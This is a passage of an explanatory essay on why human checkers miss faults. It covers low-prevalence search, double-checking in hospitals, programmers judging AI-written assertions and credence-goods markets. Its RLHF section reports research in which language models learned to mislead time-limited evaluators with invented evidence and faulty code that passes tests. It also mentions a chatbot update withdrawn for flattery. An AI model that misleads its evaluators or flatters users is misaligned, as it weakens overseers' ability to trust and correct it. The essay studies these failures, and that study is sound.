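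*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts were the only one of Wolfe's seven remedies that increased detection of rare targets. Bursts add 40% more work, since screeners must check 400 extra bags for every 1,000, and according to Chen and Howe the benefit fades within a few dozen items. Airport planting, at 2.9%, adds far less work but also raises the frequency of threats much less.

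Feedback may account for part of the benefit, as it did for Mackworth's observers. People seem to adjust how readily they report a target until they make about as many misses as false alarms, so when targets are rare, they miss a large share of them. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) used this tendency to improve detection in the laboratory by misleading people about how many targets they had missed. An employer who tried this would be lying to staff about their performance, and would lose the benefit once the staff found out. Planted errors let the employer give honest feedback often enough to have an effect.

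Planting errors has drawbacks. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest giving people a break, a different task or retraining when they miss errors, but warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Buser and colleagues mention that a screener who is used to planted threats may relax when the system reports that a suspicious bag contained no planted threat, although the bag could still hold a real one.

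### Breaks and rotation

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which the screener rests for ten minutes or moves to another task. The limit apparently comes from laboratory research on vigilance, and evidence from airports gives it little support.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, randomly assigned screeners at one airport to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20. Over four months, the 22 screeners allowed up to 60 minutes averaged 35 minutes per session and found 85.5% of planted threats. The 19 who worked the usual sessions averaged 21 minutes and found 85.7%. With so few screeners, the study could have missed a real difference of about four percentage points.

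The hit rate in the longer sessions fell over time only when screeners handled many bags per minute. An earlier study at another airport found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, detection dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues found that screeners also sped up and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, which suggests they were saving effort rather than losing the ability to recognise threats. Differences between individual screeners mattered far more than time or workload.

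Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, and on average they thought about 32 minutes was ideal. Their results therefore don't justify forcing everyone to work for an hour. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that performance did not decline during a 60-minute simulation, with or without breaks, but participants who took breaks felt less distressed. Reducing distress is a good reason for breaks even if they don't help people find more bombs.

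A ten-minute rest after every 20 minutes of work takes up a third of paid time, while one after every 40 takes up a fifth. Rotation loses less of that time if there is other useful work to do. On this evidence, an office team leader would do better to limit the pace of reviews and let people stop when they notice themselves skimming than to impose a 20-minute timer.

### Rewards, changing warnings and answering first

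Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many planted threats they find. Laboratory evidence suggests that rewards can help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the reward varied between targets than when every target carried the same reward. But how often a target appeared affected their performance more than the size of its reward did.

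A bonus for catches alone also encourages people to flag everything. If a reviewer gets $10 for each planted error caught and loses nothing for a false alarm, they earn the most by objecting to every item without reading it. The employer has to count false alarms as well, by planting some sound items or having someone else judge the objections. The employer should also stop rewarding haste. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from an approval.

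Designers can also vary the colour, layout or wording of a warning, so that people can't dismiss it by habit. This may do little for permission prompts, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when the prompts were still fairly new. A changed layout may make someone look at the prompt again without making them read the command. If every prompt changes, people soon get used to the changes, so it makes sense to reserve an unusual design for the few actions that can't be undone. A company could test this cheaply by showing half its staff a planted command in the usual design and the rest the same command in the new one.

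Another way to make people think is to ask for their answer before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues include this among their remedies because people tend to shift towards a recommendation they have already seen. It also leaves a record. If a reviewer rejects a claim, then changes their mind after seeing that the software accepted it, an auditor can tell that the reviewer had noticed something. The first answers also show how well reviewers judge without help.

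The main drawback is that the person has to do the task. Deciding yes or no on a job application might take 20 seconds, the average for Dell'Acqua's recruiters without AI, but for four hundred lines of billing code, the person would have to write the program. A reviewer could instead write down two or three cases that the code must handle, such as a refund, before looking at it. People may also stick with a first answer that is worse than the machine's, as many of the recruiters' answers were. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a designer should probably require a first answer only for a sample of decisions or for those with high stakes.

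### When a second checker helps

A second checker can catch faults that the first one misses, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same faults and whether each works less carefully because of the other.

| Arrangement | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| One checker | 60% |
| Two checkers whose misses are unrelated | 84% |
| Two checkers who both find the same half of the faults hard | 72% |
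| A second checker who always agrees with the first | 60% |
| Two checkers who each catch half as many because they rely on the other | 51% |

In the third row, each checker catches 95% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones. A second checker makes up for most random lapses but helps much less with faults that neither person understands. Two people do worse than one, as in the last row, whenever relying on each other brings their individual catch rates below about 37%.

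Hospitals have had nurses double-check children's medicines for decades. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but the second nurse rarely worked independently. Usually the first nurse had "primed" the second, for instance by saying what the dose should be. Primed double-checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

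When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, errors were fewer and less serious, according to a summary of *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Perhaps they asked a colleague because something looked wrong, which gave the colleague a real question to answer. Nurses who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful in the first place. The researchers observed the nurses without assigning them to different procedures, so they can't separate the two explanations.

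Hospital records won't show whether nurses double-checked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a completed form doesn't mean they did. The obstacles it lists include frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. Most of these are reasons to require fewer double-checks and leave time to do them properly.

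The wider evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found thirteen studies, only three of them randomised. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, the review concluded there was too little evidence to say double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies that compared the two had not established whether the second check was independent, so they may have tested mainly primed checks.

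One survey seems to count against checking selectively, but its results have other possible explanations. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check did not clearly differ from those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if checking every drug prevented errors. The units reported their own errors, so some may have been better at noticing or admitting them. Units with more errors may also have introduced selective checks in response.

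Chen and Howe report that, in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, a pair searching for rare targets missed as many as the better of the two would have missed alone. If one overlooked a target, the other tended to as well. Keeping the searchers apart should make them rely on each other less, but it can't stop both from learning that targets are rare and giving up early.

Chen and Howe tested whether the second searcher's time could be better used. In one arrangement, modelled on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two people independently searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that always had a target and came with feedback. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then confirmed or rejected what the searcher had reported.

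In the first experiment, the single searchers took longer before deciding that nothing was there, averaging 22.8 seconds against 13.5. They probably found more of the real targets, but they also seem to have raised more false alarms, and there was only weak evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from images without. A second experiment, with targets that looked more like tumours, gave similar results. Only about fourteen people searched in each experiment, none of them radiologists, and Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. It might still be worth using for checks where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, such as reviewing commands that could wipe a database.

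## What goes wrong when the checker cannot judge the work

Filters, breaks and bonuses get people to look at the work, which helps only if they would recognise a fault. The programmer who accepted the billing code had read it twice. Someone in that position still has to decide, and rarely does so at random:

1. The checker tries to test the substance of the work but doesn't know enough to do it.
2. They turn to a sign they can judge and that usually goes with good work, such as fluent writing, a confident tone, citations, passing tests or a good record.
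3. They approve work that shows the sign.
4. Over time, the people or machines that depend on this approval learn to supply the sign, whether or not the work is sound.

Relying on a sign of quality is reasonable as long as sound work shows it more often than faulty work. Suppose 95% of sound programs pass a short set of tests, and so do 40% of faulty ones. A checker who relies on the tests stops 60% of the faulty programs. If a coding agent learns what such tests check, and 95% of its faulty programs also pass, the same checker with the same effort stops only 5% of them.

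Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored AI answers over three rounds and tended to favour dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible or relevant.

Labels can mislead people too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people were more likely to fall for a fallacy in a comment labelled as written by a human, or by a human with AI assistance. They liked these labels best and felt just as confident in their judgements. They also spent less time on the comments, so the labels may have misled them partly by making them stop checking sooner.

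### Recognising a wrong assertion

Some researchers hope to make AI-written code easier to check by giving people something shorter to read. One candidate is an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can tell correct assertions from wrong ones.

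The researchers recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, and gave each of them ten short functions. Each function came with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by an older OpenAI model. Participants had to assume the function was correct and say whether the assertion was too.

One function returns the items that two lists share, without duplicates. The wrong assertion for it does not remove duplicates from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion raises an error because it checks for two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right.

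Overall, participants rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart (a d′ of about 0.6). Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall, though participants spent longer on the task when they had one. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when they had no explanation. That gap could be due to chance, but participants were clearly more confident with the incomplete explanations.

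To limit inattention, Kaufman and colleagues stopped at ten functions, because people in a pilot lost focus after that, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Even so, participants took an average of 97 seconds when they accepted a wrong assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one, so slower reading might have helped.

The extra time may instead have been spent confirming suspicions that the other programmers never had. In a follow-up study, ten developers talked through their reasoning. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that should break it, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a fault they already suspected. Someone who tried to break every assertion might still have caught more, so lack of effort could explain at least some of these misses.

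The functions were much shorter than most real programs, and everyone received the same $12 gift card however well they did. The researchers decided to compare correct and wrong assertions only after noticing the gap in their data. They found no sign that experience improved accuracy, but in the silent-defect experiment, more proficient programmers repaired more of the faults.

### Shortcuts with coding agents

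At work, programmers can run the code, question the agent and ask for a second opinion, so they have more to go on than participants in an experiment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in mid-2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They mostly reviewed the results afterwards, and often relied on something other than the code.

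| What developers relied on | What they took it to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | What the agent actually did | The agent departs from the plan |
| Passing tests | The code is correct | The tests leave out the case that fails |
| A quick look at summaries, function names or diagrams | Nothing important is wrong | The fault is in a detail, or the agent's summary is wrong |
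| The agent's judgement about an unfamiliar language or library | The agent has used it properly | The developer can't tell good use from bad |

The first three save time, and a developer who relies on them could often find the fault by reading the code. Reading the code doesn't work when the language is unfamiliar. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." If that code contains a fault that someone fluent in Go would have noticed, the developer's review was a comprehension failure.

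Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their reports agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

The interviews don't show how many faults these habits let through. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Not everyone took shortcuts, and one developer read and approved every line because their colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since agents produce more than people can fully review.

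### When a machine learns from approval

The errors a checker misses matter more when a machine learns from the checker's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

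Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to questions about long passages, and ten engineering and computer science students judged programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement or $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes per program, could run tests of their own, and earned up to $9. None of them knew whether an answer was produced before or after the training. In two of the three setups, a reward model supplied the training signal. In the third, the signal was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

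| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model based on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly made the models' answers more accurate, and the evaluators did not put less effort into checking them. The freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the training. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

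After training, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and some of these programs passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the program written after training fooled the evaluator even though it passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the one written before.

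Lack of time probably explains many of these misses. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) carefully, and someone with an hour could have looked up the invented quotations. The evaluators had to rely on how an argument sounded, even if they could have understood the passage with more time.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later cast doubt on the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. The language model was given so little of each passage that about 88% of the questions could not be answered from that text.

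Chandna and colleagues then reran the training that used general chatbot preferences. With full passages, a newer language model and revised instructions, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had meant the reward models to be flawed, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. They also said that cutting texts short is common in practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task. They would be somewhat surprised if cut-off texts explained most of the effect in the programming task.

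The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound convincing, even if they try just as hard. The flaw in the setup is also an example of the same problem, because a reward model that is never given the passage can't check the substance of an answer.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and they say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

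### Ten papers with the same flaw

AI developers hope to use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. People would then use the results to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to release. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety verdicts, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

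Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear test and that people consistently misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. If agents are trained on reviewers' approval, they will learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice, and the remaining errors will mostly be ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals.

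People can combine papers wrongly even if each paper is sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being unsafe before anyone studies it. Each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe, and a 40% chance if it is unsafe. If all ten papers are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case an unsafe system would produce reassuring results as often as a safe one. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 9%. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

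The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows how strongly errors in real safety research are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that many of the errors current AI systems make are relatively easy to catch. One of their historical examples also shows that science can recover from a shared error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it.

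The best reply is that much of this research can be tested. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about work that people can check through experiments or formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI systems could do much of that work first, and the results could help people automate the rest safely. In its own work on automating alignment research, Anthropic chose problems such as deception partly because many of them already have public benchmarks.

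This is a good reason not to apply the argument to all alignment research. But a proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and someone still has to judge whether the specification is right. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues missed half of the wrong specifications, even though the specifications were small. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* relies on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, but evaluation can be easier and still be too hard for the person who has to do it.

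Experiments also correct mistakes only if people can safely try something and see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that this may be impossible for some alignment tasks. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it. The warning by Bowkis and colleagues is therefore most convincing for the final judgement about whether to release a system, and much less convincing for the individual experiments behind it.

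### Random and systematic misses

Adding reviewers makes up for lapses of attention better than for failures of comprehension, which recur on the same items. Suppose five people independently review two faults. Each would recognise the first fault if they were paying attention, but has only a 60% chance of doing so. All five examine the second fault closely, but each has only a 10% chance of being able to recognise it. The chance that at least one reviewer catches the fault is about 99% for the first and 41% for the second.

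| Fault | One reviewer catches it | At least one of five catches it | Most of the five catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise, but reviewers lapse | 60% | 99% | 68% |
| Hard to recognise, and reviewers attend | 10% | 41% | 1% |

Going by the majority makes the hard fault less likely to be caught. Acting on any single objection makes it more likely to be caught, but also flags more sound items. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 26% of sound items, as participants did in the assertion study, 78% of sound items would draw at least one objection.

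Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that misses do cluster in this way. Participants rarely caught the wrong assertion about duplicates, but 82% caught the wrong one for the function "match_parens". For that function, 82% also rejected the correct assertion, so they weren't simply trusting whatever the AI wrote. Only about fourteen people judged each assertion, so the individual figures are rough, but chance would rarely push one so far above the average of 26%. Attention failures have patterns too, since reviewers may skip the longest files, but these don't depend on what the reviewers know.

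Reviewers also make the same mistakes as each other. In Wen and colleagues' study, different students' ratings of programs correlated with each other at 0.63, but with whether the programs were correct at only 0.49. If the students' errors had been unrelated, their ratings would have correlated with each other at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Passing the two easiest tests predicted the students' approval better (0.59) than being correct did.

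The students had similar training, which may be why they made similar mistakes, but Wen and colleagues did not compare them with people from another field. Kaufman and colleagues detected no effect of experience, so some blind spots may be common to programmers at every level.

There is less evidence on whether these errors persist when people are rested and well paid. Wen and colleagues paid the freelancers twice as much for correct judgements, but they still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about passages, which is worse than guessing at random. Neither study varied pay or rest, so we can't tell how much these would help. A bonus might at least persuade people to learn more, or to ask someone who understands the work.

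A machine or a dishonest person can exploit either kind of failure. A bored reviewer is likely to miss a harmful command buried among fifty harmless ones. But a reviewer who approves everything teaches a learning system nothing, because good and bad work earn the same reward. A careful reviewer who can't judge the work and approves whatever looks convincing rewards the system for looking more convincing, which can train it to make the errors that the reviewer can't see.

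## Relying on experts one cannot check

Car owners pay for repairs they can't assess, and managers approve the work of specialists who know far more than they do. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have long studied how people in this position can protect themselves. Most of the protections they describe either change what the expert gains from doing bad work or rely on a fact that a non-expert can check, such as whether the car starts. Few help anyone understand the work itself.

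### Credence goods

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Someone who buys wine can judge it by drinking it, but someone whose car runs well after an expensive repair cannot tell from driving it whether a cheaper one would have worked as well.

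A dishonest mechanic can exploit this in three ways:

- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces parts that were fine.
- Undertreatment: the mechanic does too little, and the car still doesn't run properly.
- Overcharging: the mechanic bills for a new filter without fitting one.

The owner will often notice undertreatment, because the problem remains, but may never discover the other two.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set up small markets of this kind in the laboratory with 936 students. Four sellers and four buyers traded in each market for 16 rounds. Each buyer needed either a minor or a major service, with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. A service was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. The minor service cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. Sellers posted a price for each,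 and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

The researchers varied two rules. Under liability, the seller had to provide a service that solved the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which service the seller had provided, so the seller could charge only for that one. The buyer still didn't know which service was needed.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
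|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Ruled out |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Ruled out | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The undertreatment figures cover buyers who needed the major service, and the overcharging figures cover those who needed and received the minor one. Overtreatment was 6% or less under every rule. Without liability, buyers earned about 1 point per round on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

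In theory, either rule should have been enough. Under verifiability, a seller who makes the same profit on both services has no reason to provide the wrong one, so sellers should attract buyers by setting prices that make the profits equal. Only about 4% of the posted prices did this. The most common pair was 6 points for the minor service and 8 for the major one, which gave the seller a profit of 4 points on the minor service and 2 on the major one. Buyers could see which service they had received, but this helped them little because they didn't know which one they needed.

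Money doesn't fully explain the sellers' choices, since they often chose the wrong service even when both were equally profitable. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a later survey with the same main title, describes a follow-up with 128 people in which fewer than a quarter behaved like pure profit-seekers. Some were generous, while others seemed willing to harm a buyer who was doing better than they were. In the original experiment, even in the market with neither rule, 27% of sellers provided the right service in every round.

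Liability looks easier to enforce in the laboratory, where the software prevented undertreatment, than it is outside, where somebody has to prove that the service failed. Kerschbamer and Sutter give the example of a patient treated for severe headaches, who knows whether the headaches have gone but can't easily prove it to a court. A repaired car may also break down a month later for a reason unrelated to the repair. Verifiability can fail too, since a mechanic who shows a customer the "replaced" parts may have taken them from another car.

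The results were similar when 96 car mechanics replaced students as the sellers in the same game. Liability again helped, and verifiability again made no noticeable difference, but the mechanics were more inclined to overtreat, at least in the early rounds.

### Reputation and competition

People who can't judge an expert's work often go back to someone who has served them well, or shop around. Dulleck and colleagues tested both strategies in an experimental market where sellers didn't have to fix the customer's problem and could charge for work they hadn't done.

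When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. But undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made buyers too trusting. The test was limited because each buyer knew only their own history with a seller.

When buyers could choose among the four sellers, 73% traded, and the average price they paid fell from 7.1 points to 5.4. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%. The 2011 paper found no clear effect of competition on undertreatment across its conditions, but Kerschbamer and Sutter call this increase significant. Either way, buyers paid less but did not get better service, and trading produced no more of the possible gains than before.

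In a field study of American garages described by Kerschbamer and Sutter, a researcher named Schneider made 91 visits with a car with several planned defects, including a loose battery cable. On some visits he said he was moving away, and on others that he lived nearby and wanted a regular mechanic. Mechanics missed at least one defect in about 80% of visits and recommended unnecessary repairs in about 30%. The prospect of repeat business didn't improve the diagnosis or the recommended repairs. It did reduce the average diagnosis fee, which customers can easily compare, from about $60 to $38.

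### Taxis, computers and teeth

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) used taxi rides in Athens to test whether experts cheat more when the customer seems to know less. Three passengers took separate taxis to the same address at almost the same time. One gave only the destination, in Greek. Another also said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. The passengers carried GPS recorders on the 348 rides, so the researchers could compare routes and calculate the correct fare.

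Drivers took longer detours with both kinds of stranger, adding roughly 5% to the distance. They overcharged 23% of the English speakers, but only 6% of the Greek speakers. Fares are the same across Greece, so a Greek visitor would know them while a foreigner might not. The researchers think this explains the difference, although they can't rule out that drivers were more willing to cheat foreigners for other reasons. Most drivers charged even the foreigners correctly, although neither party expected to meet again.

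In another experiment that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, researchers disabled one memory module in each of several identical computers and took them to 61 Austrian repair shops. The fault produced a clear error message, so a competent technician should have identified it. Some customers just asked for a bill, and others said they needed the bill for their insurance. The shops charged an average of €70 when customers didn't mention insurance and €129 when they did. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary repairs and two-thirds from charges for extra working time. Both groups of customers had the same knowledge, but the technicians had reason to think the insured ones would care less about the price.

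Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. He had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth. Under Swiss guidelines, the tooth should not have been filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Fifty of the 180, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six fillings each, across 13 different teeth in total, at a median estimated cost of 444 Swiss francs.

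Dentists were less likely to recommend unnecessary fillings when their waiting times were longer, by more than one percentage point for each extra day. This suggests some dentists recommended treatment because they had free appointments, though the researchers didn't assign waiting times, and less able dentists may also have fewer patients. The recommended fillings were spread across 13 teeth, which looks more like poor diagnosis or differing judgement than a shared sales technique. The rate of unnecessary recommendations didn't change significantly when the patient mentioned that he was also waiting for a diagnosis from an internet service.

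These patients and customers were like a checker who does not understand the work. Asking them to look harder at the X-ray or the memory module would not have helped.

### When approving the expert's choice is reasonable

A manager can refuse an expert's proposal, but that power is of little use if the manager doesn't know the alternatives. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager often keeps formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority.

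In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Some would be disastrous, so someone who knows nothing about them prefers doing nothing to choosing at random. *E* is the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and *e* is the subordinate's chance. An informed superior picks the project they like best, which is worth *B* to them. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which is worth α*B* on average. Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Before the cost of effort, the superior can expect

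*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

Suppose *B* is 100, *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.6 and α is 0.8. The superior chooses the project 20% of the time and approves the subordinate's choice 48% of the time. Otherwise, no project goes ahead. The expected value is 58.4, compared with 20 if the superior refused everything they hadn't investigated personally. Approving is reasonable, but the subordinate picks about seven in ten of the projects that go ahead.

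Closer checking takes the superior's time, and it also gives a subordinate who expects to be overruled less reason to look for good projects. If the superior doubles *E* to 0.4 and the subordinate's effort, *e*, stays the same, the expected value rises to 68.8. If *e* falls by half in response, the expected value drops to 54.4, which is lower than before the change.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, among them an overloaded superior, urgent decisions and several superiors for one subordinate. Most of these concern a superior who could have understood the proposal with more time. If the superior could not understand the work with any amount of effort, *E* is zero and the formula reduces to *e* × α × *B*. The superior then depends entirely on the subordinate's effort and on whether their interests agree. The model also assumes that the subordinate's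 favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, which is dangerous to assume about a trader or a surgeon.

### Watching the work, measuring the results or choosing the people

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) describes what a manager needs in order to control people's work. The manager can control them by watching them work only if he or she knows which actions lead to good results, and by results only if he or she can measure those results.

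| | Manager knows how the work produces results | Manager doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Results are measurable | Moon landing: watch the work or measure the results | Fashion boutique: measure the results |
| Results are hard to measure | Tin-can factory: watch the work | Research laboratory: select people and rely on shared values |

If every machine and worker in a tin-can factory follows the right steps, the cans will be good and nobody needs to inspect them. The owner of a boutique can't write rules for choosing next season's dresses, but can see how many sold and how many were discounted. Managers in the moon programme could both set out the steps and measure the results. They watched every step because a single failure would be too great a loss for them to learn by trial and error.

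A research laboratory cannot judge its scientists by their methods or their results, because nobody can list the steps that lead to a discovery, and its value may take fifty years to become clear. Ouchi argues that such organisations, which he calls clans, hire people whose long training has taught them to care about the right things, then reinforce those values through rituals such as seminars and journal publication. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is an attempt to raise α, the probability that the expert's preferred choice is also the best one for the person relying on them.

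Managers need far fewer people to keep control where they can measure results. Ouchi studied a company whose purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with a staff of 22, while its warehouses employed about 1,400 people, 150 of them managers. Purchasing was simpler to supervise because the company could judge a fair price from rival suppliers' bids and check samples of what they delivered. Competition worked because these buyers, unlike those in the credence goods experiment, could judge the goods.

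Clans have drawbacks too. The right people are hard to find and expensive, and growth or high turnover weakens the shared values. Ouchi warns that a clan can drift far off course before anyone corrects it, because its members evaluate one another slowly and subtly. His paper is a conceptual argument illustrated with examples, so it doesn't show how well selection works. The Swiss dentists are a reason for caution, since they too had long professional training and 28% of them still recommended needless fillings. A manager who can't judge the work may also misjudge the person, because commitment is easy to fake.

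Even so, relying on experts one cannot check can be better than rewarding them for whatever can be counted. If a laboratory can't measure what it wants and rewards scientists for what it can count, they will produce more of what it counts.

### Inspection and complaints

Overseers can also rely on the people affected to find faults. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, through hearings, studies and document reviews. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine decisions and complain to the agency, the courts or Congress.

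McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress did little patrolling because they sensibly preferred alarms, answering critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight. Members who patrol spend much of their time on decisions nobody objects to, and still miss most of the bad ones because they see only a sample. Complaints direct members' attention to decisions that have upset someone, and the people complaining do much of the work of finding those decisions.

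Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. Inspectors who read a random 200 will see about two of the wrong ones, and must then recognise them as wrong. A complaints system will bring in more of the wrong decisions if at least three of the 100 people affected object. Complaints ease the problem of attention, because nobody has to read through a long run of sound decisions. They sometimes ease the problem of comprehension too, because a claimant may know facts about their own case that no inspector would.

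Complaints can expose an expert's bad decision only if the people affected notice the harm and realise that the decision caused it. A driver whose car still won't start will complain, but a patient may not realise that a filling was unnecessary. People also need a way to object, which many unemployed people in Poland lost when profiling took away their right of appeal. Somebody must then be able to judge the complaint. Complaints also come only after some damage has begun, so relying on them is more suitable for a wrongly refused benefit than for an unsafe bridge.

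### How a novice can choose between experts

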